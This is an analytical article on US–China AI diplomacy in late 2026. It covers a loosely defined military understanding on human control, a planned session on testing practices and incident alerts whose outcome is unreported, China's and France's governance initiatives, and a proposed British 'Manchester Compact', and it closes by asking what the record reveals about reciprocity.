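The military understanding covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons but has much less formal backing. Both governments put the earlier statement in writing, whereas Bessent described the later understanding on television. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without defined limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations. An officer who approved a computer's list of targets in a few seconds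 would still meet Bessent's description.

Trump's announcement was a change of position, as he had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China. Xi may have persuaded him, but KJZZ points to pressures at home. Technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House cyber director, and voters in both parties had turned against the unchecked growth of data centres. These pressures might have led him to want guardrails whatever China did.

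The new tone did not ease the contest. At the same press conference, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell none. He also repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, said that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks on AI. Chan still thought a grand bargain or arms control treaty very unlikely for now. If Chan is right about Trump's confidence, the talks could become harder to hold as China catches up.

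### The session planned for 27 November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the next round of their AI dialogue to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and set up direct alerts for serious incidents, while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). By about 21 November, they had scheduled the round for the 27th, the Taiwanese newspaper UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

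No account of that session or its results appears to have come out by 5 December. The two sides may have met quietly, postponed the meeting or dropped it. The silence is awkward because holding a session by the end of November was the most easily checked promise either government made about AI in September. If they did meet, either government could confirm it with a brief statement.

Linking the AI talks to trade may be part of the problem. The September round took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and UDN reported that officials were preparing to hold the November round there too. This gives the dialogue senior leaders, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, but the people who have to define an AI incident also have to negotiate over chips, soybeans and rare earths. A failed negotiation over any of those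 could delay an alert system that both governments want.

### Governments outside the pair

China has also tried to build its own institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. The United States has rejected the idea behind any such body. Kratsios spoke of refusing "a globalist scheme of control", and Stan notes that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

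China's position also appears in smaller agreements. On 25 November 2026 the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a joint statement backing multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations. World Journal's *中荷外長會晤 願合作發展AI 加強軍事應用AI多邊治理* places the statement in the context of poor relations between the two countries in recent years. American restrictions prevent the Dutch company ASML from selling its newer chipmaking machines to China, and in 2025 the Dutch government took control of the chipmaker Nexperia from its Chinese owner. The ministers also agreed to keep talking about semiconductors. Beijing might have wanted the AI passage for its own sake, or as a goodwill gesture in talks that were mainly about chips.

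Six countries and ten companies signed France's Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

Signing the Paris Call would have revealed almost nothing about the intentions of the United States or China, because the text requires so little, but their absence reveals slightly more. The United States objects to international rules on principle, so its absence was predictable. China says it favours international governance of AI, yet it did not sign even this undemanding text, which suggests that it cares a good deal about who convenes the talks.

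On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is still a proposal, so nobody has had to accept or decline it.

Human oversight should be the easy part of the compact, since Xi and Bessent have both endorsed something like it. Disclosure and independent checks would require each power to give something up, so accepting them would reveal more about that power. The G20 is a difficult forum for the compact because Washington asked it to leave AI alone.

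### What three years of replies can settle

Neither the United States nor China is on record as having limited its own frontier AI and waited to see what the other would do, so the record cannot show whether either would match the other's limit. The two rejections of a slowdown do not show this either, because they were responses to companies whose country's president had already refused the idea.

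Friendly statements don't seem to depend much on how the other side has acted. China promised more cooperation on AI in September, after a summer of improving relations, and again in November, three days after the chip rule. Statements made regardless of the other side's actions are poor evidence of reciprocity, though they may still help keep the two governments talking. The public record also omits anything the governments have told each other privately, and both had reasons to present each summit as a success.

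Seven of the ten episodes fell within eight months of 2026 and involved the same two presidents and usually the same US Treasury secretary, so the episodes are also not independent tests. A change in any of these people could change the pattern.

Better evidence may arrive soon, because the trade truce runs out in January 2027 and the grace period for overseas data centres ends in mid-February. If China cut off mineral exports when American officials began refusing licences, and restored them when the officials relented, that would show it responds to American chip policy step by step. For AI safety, the most revealing event would be a message through the incident channel about an accident the other side had not noticed. No government would send such a message by coincidence, and the reply would also be worth studying.
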